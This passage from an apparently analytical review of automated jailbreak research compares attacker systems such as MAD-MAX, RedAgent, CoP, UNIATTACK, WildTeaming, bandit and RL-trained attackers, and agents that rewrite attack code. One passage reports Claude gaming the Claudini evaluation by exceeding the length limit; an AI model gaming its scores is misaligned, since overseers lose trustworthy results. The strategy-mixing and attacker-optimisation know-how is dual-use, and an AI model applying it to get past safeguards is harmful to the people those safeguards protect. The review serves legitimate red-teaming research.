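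The appendix contains only the goals and the instructions for the models, with no test of any component alone. Merging probably contributed little on Gemini-Pro, because it begins only after a failed first round and the average search there lasted 1.9 rounds. The starting prompts are a more likely source of the gain, but they could have been better either because the library contained strong strategies or because MAD-MAX combined them. A run with one strategy per branch instead of two, and everything else unchanged, would help separate these explanations.

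Another weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged the answers and, in half of the test, was also the target. The search ends when the judge gives a score of 10, so any false positive counts as a success. Schoepf and colleagues report no check of the scores by a second judge or by people. Both methods had the same judge, so this doesn't necessarily favor MAD-MAX, but it makes success rates close to 100% less certain.

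The targets are also old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and Google has long since replaced Gemini-Pro. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) describes a newer attacker that has a fixed library and uses a judge's detailed feedback to decide whether to refine a prompt or switch strategies. This attacker outperformed other automated attackers but had lower success rates on more resistant models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5. MAD-MAX's near-perfect scores are unlikely to carry over to such models.

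Schoepf and colleagues present fine-tuning as a main reason for building MAD-MAX. They cite earlier findings that fine-tuning makes models easier to jailbreak, and argue that companies need a cheap way to retest a model whenever they change it. At 12.9 queries per success, breaking 48 goals takes about 620 queries to the target, which is few enough for regular use. However, they tested no fine-tuned models, so the results don't show whether MAD-MAX can detect a change in a model's safety. Because MAD-MAX already breaks 96% of goals on the original model, its success rate could barely rise if fine-tuning weakened the model further. Queries per success might be a more sensitive measure.

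### RedAgent and the size of its memory

The attacker in *RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also has a collection of strategies, but it normally uses one per prompt and changes it between attempts. A planner model chooses the strategy. Its long-term memory holds strategies and records of past successes, and its short-term memory holds notes on the last few attempts. After each failure, the planner can retry the same prompt, reword it, switch strategies or steer the attack back to the goal.

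In a test with 50 goals and up to 40 queries per goal, RedAgent achieved 92% to 100% of the goals against five models, including GPT-4, and 74% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TAP's success rate ranged from 22% on Claude to 90% on Vicuna. This comparison is fairer than most because every method used GPT-3.5 as its attacker and people checked the results. The results also show that an attacker can reach very high success rates on models of that period without routinely combining strategies in a prompt.

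The memory appears to account for much of RedAgent's advantage. Xu and colleagues varied the number of long-term entries, with GPT-3.5 as the target:

| Entries allowed | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 52% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 76% | 3.6 |
| 25 | 92% | 4.7 |
| 50 | 72% | 3.5 |

With no entries in its memory, RedAgent did no better than PAIR, which succeeded on 64% of goals against the same target in the main test. RedAgent's success rate rose to 92% with 25 entries and fell to 72% with 50. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large memory contains redundant information and is too long for the planner to handle, since the planner receives every entry at once.

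Schoepf and colleagues cite this drop as a reason for MAD-MAX's two-step selection. This precaution is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The extra entries were records of past attacks, not new strategies, and the planner was GPT-3.5, which was much worse at handling long texts than current models are. Xu and colleagues also did not test sizes between 25 and 50, so the point at which performance starts to fall is unknown.

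RedAgent has a collection of 45 strategies, but on every model for which Xu and colleagues ranked them, the five most common accounted for more than half of its successes. On GPT-4, misrepresentation alone accounted for 58.7%. A large library may therefore help mainly because it is likely to include the few strategies a particular model is weak against.

### Composition-of-Principles

Xiong, Chen and Ho (2025), in *CoP*, let the attacker decide how many techniques to combine. Composition-of-Principles gives it seven ways of changing a prompt, such as expanding it, rephrasing it or altering its style. These are closer to editing operations than to strategies like role-play. The attacker, usually the model Grok-2, works in four steps:

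1. It turns the goal into a first jailbreak prompt, the seed, using whatever techniques it likes.
2. It chooses one or more of the seven principles and applies them all at once to the best prompt so far.
3. A judge scores the target's answer, and also scores how closely the new prompt matches the original goal.
4. If the answer scores higher than before, the new prompt becomes the starting point for the next attempt. The method discards prompts that have drifted too far from the goal.

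On HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, CoP succeeded on 71% to 77% of the requests against six open models and 88.75% against GPT-4 Turbo. The best competing method, AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own strategy library, succeeded on only 36.6% against Llama 2 7B, compared with CoP's 77.0%, but nearly matched CoP against GPT-4 Turbo, at 88.5%.

The figures for rival methods appear to come mostly from earlier papers, which didn't use Grok-2 as the attacker. When Xiong and colleagues replaced Grok-2 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, CoP's success rate on Llama 2 7B fell to 67.5%, still well ahead of AutoDAN-Turbo's. The choice of attacker matters, but it probably doesn't explain CoP's whole lead. Running TAP with Grok-2 would be a better check.

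The judge that guides the search matters even more. On OpenAI's o1, CoP's success rate rose from 27.3% to 69.7% when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 as the judge. Both runs used the same principles, though the sample was small. Xiong and colleagues explain that GPT-4 scored answers too harshly, so the search discarded prompts that had worked.

The CoP paper doesn't test the method without composition, and its other figures leave composition's contribution unclear. The published algorithm first sends the seed prompt to the target, and the attacker composes principles only if the seed fails. Successful attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro took an average of 1.36 queries. If this count includes the seed, at least 64% of successes came from the seed alone, since every other success needed two or more queries.

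Another set of figures suggests the opposite. Xiong and colleagues counted which principles appeared in successful attacks on six models, with 150 goals for each model. The most common choice, only expanding the prompt, accounted for 78 successes, or 12%, which implies about 650 successes with recorded principles. CoP's success rates on those models imply about 690 successes in total, only slightly more. So either the query count leaves out the seed, or the method doesn't usually try the seed alone. A separate success rate for the seed would show how much the principles add.

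Among successful attacks, a single principle was the most common choice, followed by expansion with an inserted phrase, at 9.8%. The count leaves out failed attacks, so it doesn't show which choices had the highest success rate.

### UNIATTACK

The previous attackers choose strategies separately for each goal. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNIATTACK, which uses pilot tests to find mixtures that it can apply to any goal. It starts with at least three known attacks that target different defenses: filters on the user's input, the model's own safety training, and checks on the model's output. A language model condenses each attack into one sentence. If the sentence keeps less than half of the original attack's success rate, UNIATTACK revises it, and eventually discards it if it still falls short.

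Another step combines the surviving sentences into a template with a space for the goal. The template enters the final library only if it beats all of its component attacks in a pilot test. If it doesn't, the model rewrites it and tries again, for up to five rounds. The finished templates need no further adjustment, so each attack takes a single query.

On 520 goals from AdvBench, UNIATTACK had an average success rate of 87.2% across eight models with safety measures. The four rival methods averaged between 25.0% and 53.0%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UNIATTACK reached 35.6%, compared with 2.1% for PAIR. Wang and colleagues report that UNIATTACK needed only 1.01 to 2.81 calls per success, but these figures are the inverses of its success rates, so they leave out the calls made during the pilot tests.

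The size of the lead is doubtful for three reasons. PAIR succeeded on only 29.0% of goals against a version of Llama 3 with no safety training, which suggests it ran poorly in this setup. Wang and colleagues also evaluated PAIR only on its final prompt, whereas PAIR normally counts a goal as broken if any attempt succeeds. The first stage of their judging uses a toxic-language classifier, but an answer can contain toxic language without helping with the goal.

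UNIATTACK was tested with parts removed or replaced. The average success rate on the eight models was about 46% when a fixed set of condensed attacks replaced the ones found by testing, about 54% with the tested attacks but no polished template, and zero with neither the tested attacks nor the polished template. Some of the percentages, such as 13.33%, are impossible with 520 goals, so the reduced versions were probably run on smaller samples.

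These results show that the choice of attacks and the wording around them both affect success. They don't show how much of the success comes from combining attacks, because no version puts a single attack into an equally polished template. UNIATTACK also discards every template that fails to beat its component attacks, so its success shows that good mixtures exist but not how common they are.

The four attackers differ in what they combine and how they choose it. Three of the studies include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and PAIR, which gives some basis for comparison:

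| Attacker | What it combines | What makes the choice | ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PAIR in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD-MAX | Pairs from 129 strategies, then attempts from different branches | GPT-3.5 Turbo, for each goal | Not tested | Not tested |
| RedAgent | Usually one strategy per prompt, with changes between attempts | GPT-3.5 planner with a memory | 74% | 38% |
| CoP | One or more of seven principles | Grok-2, for each attempt | 38% | 2% |
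| UNIATTACK | Condensed forms of at least three attacks | Pilot tests | 35.6% | 2.1% |

PAIR's results range from 2% to 38% on nominally the same model because the studies used different goals, judges, attacker models and query budgets. Those differences changed PAIR's result by as much as the gap between RedAgent and the other two, so readers can't use the table to rank the newer attackers.

### Mixing or better starting prompts

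None of these tests isolates mixing. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, do so by applying simple strategies one after another, with no search or feedback. They took 12 strategies and tested every ordered pair, 132 in all, on 520 goals and three models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. A language model rewrote each goal using strategy A, then rewrote the result using strategy B. A pair counted as a real gain only if both strategies were still recognizable in the final prompt and

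ASR(A, then B) > max(ASR(A), ASR(B))

Only 5% to 14% of pairs met both conditions, depending on the model, and no pair did so on all three models. Some strategies were incompatible. For example, when the first rewrite disguised individual characters, the altered text interfered with the second rewrite, and most such pairs produced no prompt in which both strategies were recognizable. When Bugnot and colleagues excluded the half of the pairs in which both strategies survived least often, the share with a real gain roughly doubled but was still a minority.

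Much of the apparent benefit of mixing came from one strong strategy, fictional framing. Used alone, it succeeded on 63.1% of goals with DeepSeek, 69.9% with GPT-3.5 and 46.6% with GPT-4, while most other strategies stayed below 20%. Adding it to a weak strategy greatly improved the weak strategy's results, but the pair still did worse than fictional framing alone. Comparing such a pair only with its weaker strategy would make mixing look very effective.

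This supports the view that a library helps mainly because it contains strong strategies. But Bugnot and colleagues tested a crude form of mixing on old models. MAD-MAX has a model write one prompt that combines both strategies, chooses pairs to suit the goal and revises them after failures. A search can also benefit from good pairs even when they are rare. If 5% to 14% of pairs produce real gains, four random pairs have a 19% to 45% chance of including at least one that does.

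An attacker who can make several queries can also try strategies one at a time. On GPT-4, the second-best strategy in Bugnot and colleagues' test succeeded on 13.9% of goals. If its successes were independent of those from fictional framing, trying both would succeed on 54% of goals. A mixture of the two would have to beat that figure, not just fictional framing's 46.6%, to outperform two separate attempts.

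*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested PAIR with three different sets of starting instructions. After three rounds of refinement, the best set alone succeeded on 69% of goals on Mistral-7B and 75% on a small Qwen model. At least one of the three sets succeeded on 88% and 93% of goals, respectively. Using all three sets separately therefore raised coverage by 18 or 19 percentage points without mixing them. Some of that increase must come from the extra queries, since running all three takes up to three times as many.

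Choosing strategies to suit each goal may improve an attacker's speed more than its success rate. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) tests an attacker that combines strategies in both text and images. The attacker succeeded on 94% of goals in an average of 3.24 queries when it combined strategies at random, and on all goals in an average of 1.90 queries when a planner chose the combinations. Both versions mixed strategies, so the comparison shows the value of the planner, not of mixing.

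Mixing strategies in one prompt should have an advantage over trying them separately when each strategy gets past only one of the target's defenses. Suppose a filter blocks requests with harmful words, and the model behind it refuses requests with harmful aims. If disguised wording gets past only the filter and role-play gets past only the model, each strategy fails on its own however many queries the attacker has, but a prompt that uses both might succeed.

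Wang and colleagues' test of layered defenses fits this explanation. They attacked the Llama 3 model without safety training, then added keyword filtering, safety alignment and refusal policies. The success rate fell from 92.9% to 1.3% for an attack that only encodes the request, from 71.7% to 10.6% for one that uses nested fictional scenes, and from 98.1% to 59.6% for UNIATTACK. However, LLM-Fuzzer, which repeatedly alters existing jailbreak prompts, still succeeded on 41.9% of goals. Persistent search therefore achieved much of what the mixture did, though it needed far more queries. Part of UNIATTACK's remaining lead may also come from the wording of its templates, which, unlike the two simpler attacks, had been through several rounds of testing and rewriting.

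## Benchmark tests of attackers that learn which mixtures work

There are more than 8 trillion ways to combine one of 50,500 harmful requests with two of 13,311 attack strategies. In 10,000 attempts, an attacker would try about one in 900 million of them. It can pick combinations at random or use the results of earlier attempts to choose better ones. MAD-MAX picks strategies to suit each goal, but it doesn't use its results on one goal to choose strategies for the next.

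The 8 trillion figure comes from *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's requests and strategies are the public data behind WildTeaming, an attacker that picks from them at random.

### WildTeaming's random mixtures

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) draws its strategies from people who tried to get around chatbots' safeguards on their own initiative. The research team took flagged conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs and kept about 16,850 prompts that made a weakly protected model give a harmful answer. They identified 35 strategies by hand in about 200 of the prompts, then used GPT-4 to search the whole set for these and new ones. They found 105,438 instances, which form 5,688 clusters of similar strategies.

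The users' prompts contained an average of 6.3 strategies, compared with 4.6 for PAIR's and 4.7 for TAP's. Mixing strategies is therefore normal both in handwritten jailbreaks and in those generated by attackers with no explicit mixing step.

WildTeaming samples several attack strategies and has a language model, Mixtral, use them to rewrite a harmful request. One filter then discards prompts that have drifted off topic, and another discards those that have become too harmless. The target model's answers don't affect which strategies WildTeaming samples next.

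On 159 HarmBench goals, WildTeaming and PAIR had similar success rates, with 79.9% and 78.6% on GPT-4 and 93.1% and 94.3% on Vicuna. The gap was much larger when the task was to find several different attacks on each goal. Each method had 30 tries per goal, and its score was the average of its success rates at finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks, meaning attacks with a cosine similarity below 0.75. WildTeaming scored 60.1% on GPT-4 and 88.1% on Vicuna, while PAIR scored 44.9% and 59.5%. However, PAIR is designed to find a single jailbreak per goal, so this test doesn't suit it.

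Random sampling keeps the attacks varied, but it also spends attempts on strategies that rarely work on the target.

### Exploration and exploitation

An attacker that learns from its results must divide its attempts between using what has worked best so far (exploitation) and trying options whose value is still uncertain (exploration). Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In red teaming, each strategy or mixture corresponds to a machine, and each jailbreak corresponds to a payout.

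Learning separately for each target makes sense because the best strategy differs between models. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of conversation that start with harmless questions and gradually escalate. On Llama 3.1 8B, conversations about computer security succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% for conversations about programming. On Amazon Nova Pro, the programming conversations succeeded 77.5% of the time and the security conversations 44.5%.

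Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, compared two rules for choosing among ten strategies, each with its own fine-tuned attacker. The first rule, ε-greedy, picks the strategy with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The second, upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the strategy with the highest value of

success rate so far + √2 × √(ln t / n)

where t is the total number of attempts and n is the number made with that strategy. The second term is a bonus for strategies with few attempts. For example, after 100 attempts, a strategy with 24 successes in 60 tries has a value of 0.40 + 0.39 = 0.79, and one with 3 successes in 10 tries has a value of 0.30 + 0.96 = 1.26. UCB would try the second strategy next, while ε-greedy would usually stay with the first.

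On GPT-4o, ε-greedy succeeded on 36.6% of goals with one attempt per goal and 85.6% with ten. UCB succeeded on 29.8% with one attempt and 93.3% with ten. This pattern is to be expected, because an attacker with only one attempt per goal risks losing a goal whenever it tries a worse strategy. With ten attempts, only one has to succeed, so it helps to try strategies that work on different goals.

The evidence for this pattern is weak, though. It comes from keyword matching on about 100 goals. On HarmBench, where a trained classifier judged the answers, ε-greedy did better than UCB on five of six models even with ten attempts per goal, and trailed by only half a point on the sixth.

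### How Adaptive Instruction Composition works

Ten strategies are few enough for a program to keep a separate record of each. With trillions of combinations, it will never try most of them even once, so it has to predict their success from results on similar ones. Zymet and colleagues do this with a small neural network. Each trial has six steps:

1. The program draws 500 random candidates, each consisting of one request and one or more strategies.
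2. The program computes a 768-number embedding of each part, compresses it to 10 numbers and joins the results, so that 20 numbers represent a candidate with one request and one strategy.
3. The network predicts each candidate's chance of success from these numbers, and the program calculates how uncertain the prediction is.
4. For each candidate, the program draws a random score from a bell curve centered on the prediction. The curve is wider when the prediction is more uncertain. The candidate with the highest score wins. This method is called Thompson sampling.
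5. Mixtral writes an attack from the winning request and strategies, the target answers it, and the judge, Llama Guard 2, returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
6. The program adjusts the network so that its predictions better match the results so far, and lowers the uncertainty for similar candidates. If the attack succeeded, it bars that exact combination from later trials.

Because similar texts have similar embeddings, each result also changes the predictions for combinations that the program has never tried. If a fictional framing works for a request about fraud, the predictions should rise for related framings and requests. The network learned faster with an embedding model trained to place similar sentences close together than with BERT, an older language model without that training.

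The uncertainty calculation contains a parameter, λ, that trades success against variety. In the simplified form that the program uses, the variance of a candidate's score is

σ² = Σⱼ gⱼ² × λ / (λ + Gⱼ)

where the sum runs over the network's weights. Here gⱼ measures how much the prediction would change with a small change to weight j, and Gⱼ is the sum of gⱼ² over all the candidates selected so far. On the first trial every Gⱼ is zero, so λ cancels out and has no effect on the variance. After that, a smaller λ makes the variance shrink faster. Once Gⱼ reaches 1, a given gⱼ contributes half as much variance as it did at the start if λ is 1, but only 1% as much if λ is 0.01. A small λ also lets training move the weights further from their starting values, so the network can fit the results more closely.

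If two candidates have predictions of 0.40 and 0.30 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20, respectively, the second gets the higher random score about 31% of the time. If both standard deviations were a tenth as large, the second would almost never score higher. An attacker with a λ of 1 therefore explores, while one with a λ of 0.1 or 0.01 exploits.

### Results of the 10,000-trial runs

Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials for each setting on three models, with one strategy per prompt. The table gives the success rate per attempt:

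| Target | Random choice | Exploring setting | Exploiting setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The exploring setting produced more successful attacks with almost no loss of variety. On Llama 3 70B, it raised the number of successes from 876 to 1,552, while the average cosine similarity between successful attacks rose only from 0.262 to 0.265. Successful attacks from the exploiting setting were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.352. Its 4,500 successes came from only 1,052 different requests, an average of more than four per request.

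The narrowing happened gradually. In the exploiting run on Mistral, the average similarity between successful requests rose from 0.15 over the first 500 successes to 0.33 by the end. In the exploring run, it stayed between 0.15 and 0.16.

These figures suggest that the network learned which requests to make, not just which strategies to use. The attacker chooses its own goals in these runs, and some requests in the pool, such as one about coping with severe anxiety without medical help, are far milder than others. In a cluster analysis of the attacks on Llama 3 70B, those from the exploiting setting concentrated more on medical and health subjects than those from the exploring setting. An attacker that learns to avoid difficult requests will have a higher success rate even if it learns nothing about strategies.

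Zymet and colleagues observe that the exploiting setting narrowed its requests much more than its strategies. On Mistral, 500 successes still contained about 480 different strategies. They infer that the targets have safeguards against particular subjects but not necessarily against particular kinds of strategy. But the strategy count may overstate the variety. The pool has 13,311 strategies, more than twice the number of clusters WildTeaming reports, so it probably contains many near-duplicates.

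The main runs used one strategy per prompt, so they don't test mixtures. Zymet and colleagues also ran the system with three strategies per prompt, but this did not raise the success rate. Choosing strategies at random succeeded on 25.0% of attempts on Mistral and 17.7% on Llama 3.3 70B, almost the same as with one strategy. With the exploiting setting, success on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55.8% to 37.1%, probably because the network had more inputs and learned more slowly.

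The attacks did become more varied. The number of different requests among the successful attacks on Llama 3.3 70B rose from 1,900 to 2,725, and their average similarity fell from 0.240 to 0.170. Zymet and colleagues therefore see the number of strategies as another way to control variety. But slower learning alone would also tend to increase variety, because it leaves the attacker's choices closer to random.

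### Using a trained network on another model

Zymet and colleagues also trained a network on one target for 10,000 trials and then used it on another for 5,000 trials without further training. The network's policy for choosing requests and strategies carries over to the second target, while Mixtral still writes new prompts for each attempt.

| Trained on | Used on | Random choice | Exploring setting | Exploiting setting |
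|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 18.4% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 31.2% | 55.5% |

All four transferred policies did better than random choice. On Mistral, the exploiting policy trained on Llama 3 70B nearly matched the 56.7% success rate of the one trained on Mistral. The exploiting policy trained on Mistral lost much of its advantage on Llama 3 70B, where it reached 25.4%, compared with 45.0% for a policy trained on that model. Training on the more resistant model may be the better choice, though one pair of models is little evidence for a general rule. The attacks stayed about as varied as before, with an average similarity of 0.364 on Llama 3 70B and 0.332 on Mistral for the exploiting policies.

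The comparison slightly favors the transferred policies, which were fully trained from the first trial, while the original success rates include early trials in which the network had learned little. This could explain why the exploring policy from Mistral did better on Llama 3 70B than the one trained on that model (18.4% versus 15.5%). Flaws in the test could also carry over, because both targets had the same request pool and judge. A policy that favors mild requests, or answers that Llama Guard 2 wrongly counts as harmful, would score well on both.

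A separate test on HarmBench avoids the problem of self-chosen goals by giving the network 400 fixed goals and letting it choose only the strategy. The network first trained for 10,000 trials on the target with WildTeaming's data. It then succeeded on 100% of the goals on Mistral and 93.4% on Llama 3 70B, compared with 97.6% and 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best competing method, and 62.5% and 24.4% for TAP.

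But the system could make up to 150 attempts at each goal, and Zymet and colleagues took the competing methods' scores from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper instead of running those methods. If all goals were equally hard and attempts were independent, a success rate of just 1.8% per attempt would be enough to reach 93.4%. The comparison also lacks the most useful baseline, choosing strategies at random with the same 150 attempts. Without it, the HarmBench scores show that the whole system is effective, but not how much the learning contributed.

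### AutoRedTeamer's memory of combinations

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose attacks based on a record of past results. The system starts with four attacks designed by people, including PAIR, and a separate agent adds eight more, many of them based on published research. The record contains earlier prompts and the attacks used on them, each attack's success rate and the computation it needs, and the results of different combinations. For a new prompt, the model looks up similar cases and picks an attack. If that fails, it can apply another on top.

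AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of 240 HarmBench goals against Llama 3.1 70B and 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 67% and 5% for the best competing search methods. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 69%, lower than AutoDAN-Turbo's 76%.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the memory, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 69% to 43%. With attacks chosen at random, it was 12%. Some of the component attacks do much better alone. PAIR succeeded on 53% of goals on GPT-4o, and an attack that encodes words as pictures made of text succeeded on 39%. Stacking attacks at random therefore seems to lower the success rate, which fits Bugnot and colleagues' finding that many strategies interfere with each other. The memory may help largely by helping the model avoid bad combinations.

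Zhou and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that a mixture of attacks can succeed more often than any of its parts alone. They took the ten most successful combinations from the memory and tested each one separately on Llama 3.1 70B. The best pair, a human-written jailbreak and the picture encoding, succeeded on 83% of goals, compared with 63% for the jailbreak alone and 40% for the encoding alone.

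The pair's advantage is probably somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues selected the pair from many combinations using results on the same benchmark. This fixed pair did as well as the full system, which scored 82%. On this model, learning was useful for finding the pair, and choosing attacks separately for each goal seems to have added little.

### STAR's recombination of strategies inside a model

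*STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) blends strategies inside a language model to create new ones, rather than putting two known strategies into one prompt. The method works with the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Adding a suitable list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations changes what the model writes.

Liu and colleagues began with 100 known strategies. For each one, they trained a steering vector that makes a small model, Qwen3-4B, write descriptions of that strategy. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the 100 vectors differ. A new vector is

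v = m + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ

where m is the average of the original vectors, each cᵢ is one of the main directions, and each wᵢ is a random weight. The weights vary more for directions in which the original strategies differ more. With v added to its activations, the model responds to a request for a jailbreak strategy by describing a new one. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, turns the description and a goal into a prompt.

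The resulting strategies were more varied than the 100 starting strategies. Their descriptions, which contain no goals, had an average pairwise distance of 0.50, compared with 0.35 for the starting strategies and 0.16 for strategies that Qwen3-4B wrote without steering.

STAR also had a high success rate, but its strategies contributed less than its trained prompt writer. On Llama 2 7B, STAR reached 77%, compared with 45% for AutoDAN-Turbo. When Liu and colleagues replaced the trained writer with an untrained model given a few examples to imitate, the rate fell to 41%. When they kept the trained writer, the rate was 76% with strategies from GPT-4 Turbo and 75% with random strategies from STAR. STAR's strategies made more difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the success rate was 76% with them and 43% with GPT-4 Turbo's.

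Variety had little effect on success in these tests. Starting with 20 strategies instead of 100 cut the average distance from 0.50 to 0.18, but the success rate on Llama 2 7B fell only from 77% to 76%. Liu and colleagues also passed STAR's strategies to GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly alters attacks and builds on the successful ones. This raised the success rate and reduced variety, as exploitation did in Zymet and colleagues' runs.

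### Agents that rewrite the attack program

All these systems search within a procedure that people designed. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, let an AI coding agent change the procedure itself. In each cycle, the agent edits the program that generates attacks, and a fixed test runs the new version for five minutes. Three judge models from different companies vote on each answer. The program's score is

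S = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (variety + novelty + category coverage + target coverage)

Variety is the average distance between prompts, and novelty is the share of prompts that differ clearly from those of the last three cycles. The two coverage terms reward success across categories of harm and across target models. If the score rises, the agent keeps its edit; otherwise, it restores the previous version. The weights favor exploitation, since a gain of 10 percentage points in success offsets a drop of 0.6 in variety.

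To find out how much the freedom to edit matters, Gautam and colleagues ran three versions on GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each, starting from the same nine strategies:

| What the agent could change | Average ASR, cycles 18–30 | Best ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and new strategy templates | 64% | 83% |
| Anything in the program | 79% | 85% |

The unrestricted agent wrote eight new prompt builders that each combine two or more of the starting strategies. It also added rules that match the framing to the subject of the request. Gautam and colleagues credit both changes for the higher success rate. This is plausible, but the agent made both in the same run, so the test can't separate their effects. The comparison also seems to rest on a single run of each version, and the best cycles of the last two versions are only two points apart.

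Mixtures played a smaller part in two longer runs. Against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3, three of the original strategies produced 90% of the jailbreaks. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the original strategies succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. The agent then developed two new techniques, one for each model, which produced 97% of the jailbreaks. The two runs together took about 15 hours and cost $116.

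Gautam and colleagues turned each run's successes into a fixed set of 200 prompts. On five models that the agent had not attacked during its search, the first set succeeded 40.0% of the time on average and the second 35.7%, compared with 23.0% for the best existing set. On GPT-5.2, the two sets succeeded only 3.0% and 8.5% of the time. When Gautam and colleagues sent the prompts again, only about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, so a single success is a noisy signal for any attacker that learns from its results.

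In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents use a similar loop to write new white-box attack algorithms, and can draw on more than 30 published ones. The agents' best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 new harmful requests against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety classifier from OpenAI, compared with 47.5% for the best published algorithm.

The agents achieved this mainly by recombining parts of published algorithms and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare, and the agents relied heavily on the library. On a test where lower scores are better, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 with the full library but only 2.12 when it started from one basic algorithm, even though it could search the internet. GPT-5.5 scored 1.06 and 6.03, respectively. The two best agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, also independently arrived at the same main idea, so running several agents doesn't guarantee varied attacks.

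*Claudini* suggests that its setup may have held the agents back, because they had to run a complete attack to test each idea. Late in one run, after Claude stopped finding real improvements, it began to game the evaluation score, for example by exceeding the length limit for the attack text. Its training score improved dramatically, but the changes did not work on requests outside the training set.

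## Training runs that follow an attacker as it learns

Most of the attackers in the last section learn which strategies to give a language model, but the model itself stays the same. Other attackers are fine-tuned on the results of their own attempts, which makes them more likely to write the kinds of prompts that worked. After training, they usually succeed more often but use fewer kinds of attack. Some recent studies measure the attacker throughout training, not just at the end, and can show when its range of attacks begins to narrow.

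### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes prompts, a judge scores the target's answers, and each update makes high-scoring prompts more probable. Training tries to maximize the expected reward

J = Σₓ π(x) R(x)

where π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x and R(x) is the reward for it. If two prompts always succeed, J is the same whether the attacker alternates between them or writes only one of them forever.

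The updates also favor whichever successful prompt is already more common. In the simplest case, where each prompt has its own adjustable score, one step of training changes that score in proportion to

π(x) × (R(x) − J)

Suppose the attacker writes prompt A 60% of the time, prompt B 30% and prompt C 10%. A and B always succeed, and C always fails. J is then 0.9, so A's score rises by 0.06 and B's by only 0.03, although they work equally well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes mode collapse to the objective itself.

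The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attacker's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model π₀. Training then maximizes J − β × KL(π‖π₀), where β is the weight of the penalty. In theory this preserves variety, because the best possible attacker is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(R(x)/β)

which keeps equally successful prompts in their original proportions. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model may be unable to reach this ideal. If β is small, training then favors whichever reachable model succeeds most often, however far it has drifted from the original.

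For example, a broad attacker might have a 90% success rate and a divergence of 1, while a narrow attacker has a 95% success rate and a divergence of 5. With a β of 0.1, the broad attacker scores 0.80 and the narrow one 0.45. With a β of 0.005, the narrow attacker scores higher, at 0.925 to the broad attacker's 0.895. A large β helps preserve variety, but it also keeps the attacker close to a model that may be bad at attacking.

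### Rewards for novelty

An early remedy was to pay the attacker for prompts unlike its previous ones. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model to maximize the average value of

R(y) − β × KL(π‖π₀) − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

where R(y) is the toxicity of the target's answer. The third term is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. B₁ and B₂ are novelty rewards that fall as a prompt becomes more similar to earlier ones, measured by word overlap and by embeddings. The λ weights set how much each term counts.

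This attacker drew more toxic answers from two instruction-following models, and wrote more varied prompts, than an attacker trained without the extra terms. Simpler changes were less effective. A larger KL weight increased variety but reduced success, and a higher sampling temperature added less variety than the novelty rewards did. The entropy bonus alone had little effect on variety, since an attacker can be random and still choose among a few familiar prompts.

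Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew answers a classifier rated as toxic from Llama 2 7B, a model with safety training. However, their published examples include harmless questions about doctors, cooks and college football. Llama 2 gave polite but confused answers, which the classifier rated 51% to 94% likely to be toxic. Searching for novel prompts can therefore turn up classifier errors as well as weaknesses in the target model.

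Novelty rewards have done poorly in some later tests. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an attacker trained with a novelty reward produced no successful prompts against Gemma 2B or Llama 2 7B. When successes are rare, an attacker can earn most of its reward from prompts that are new but don't work.

### GFlowNets

Lee and colleagues changed the objective instead of adding to it. They trained the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which aims to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

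π(x) = R(x) / Z

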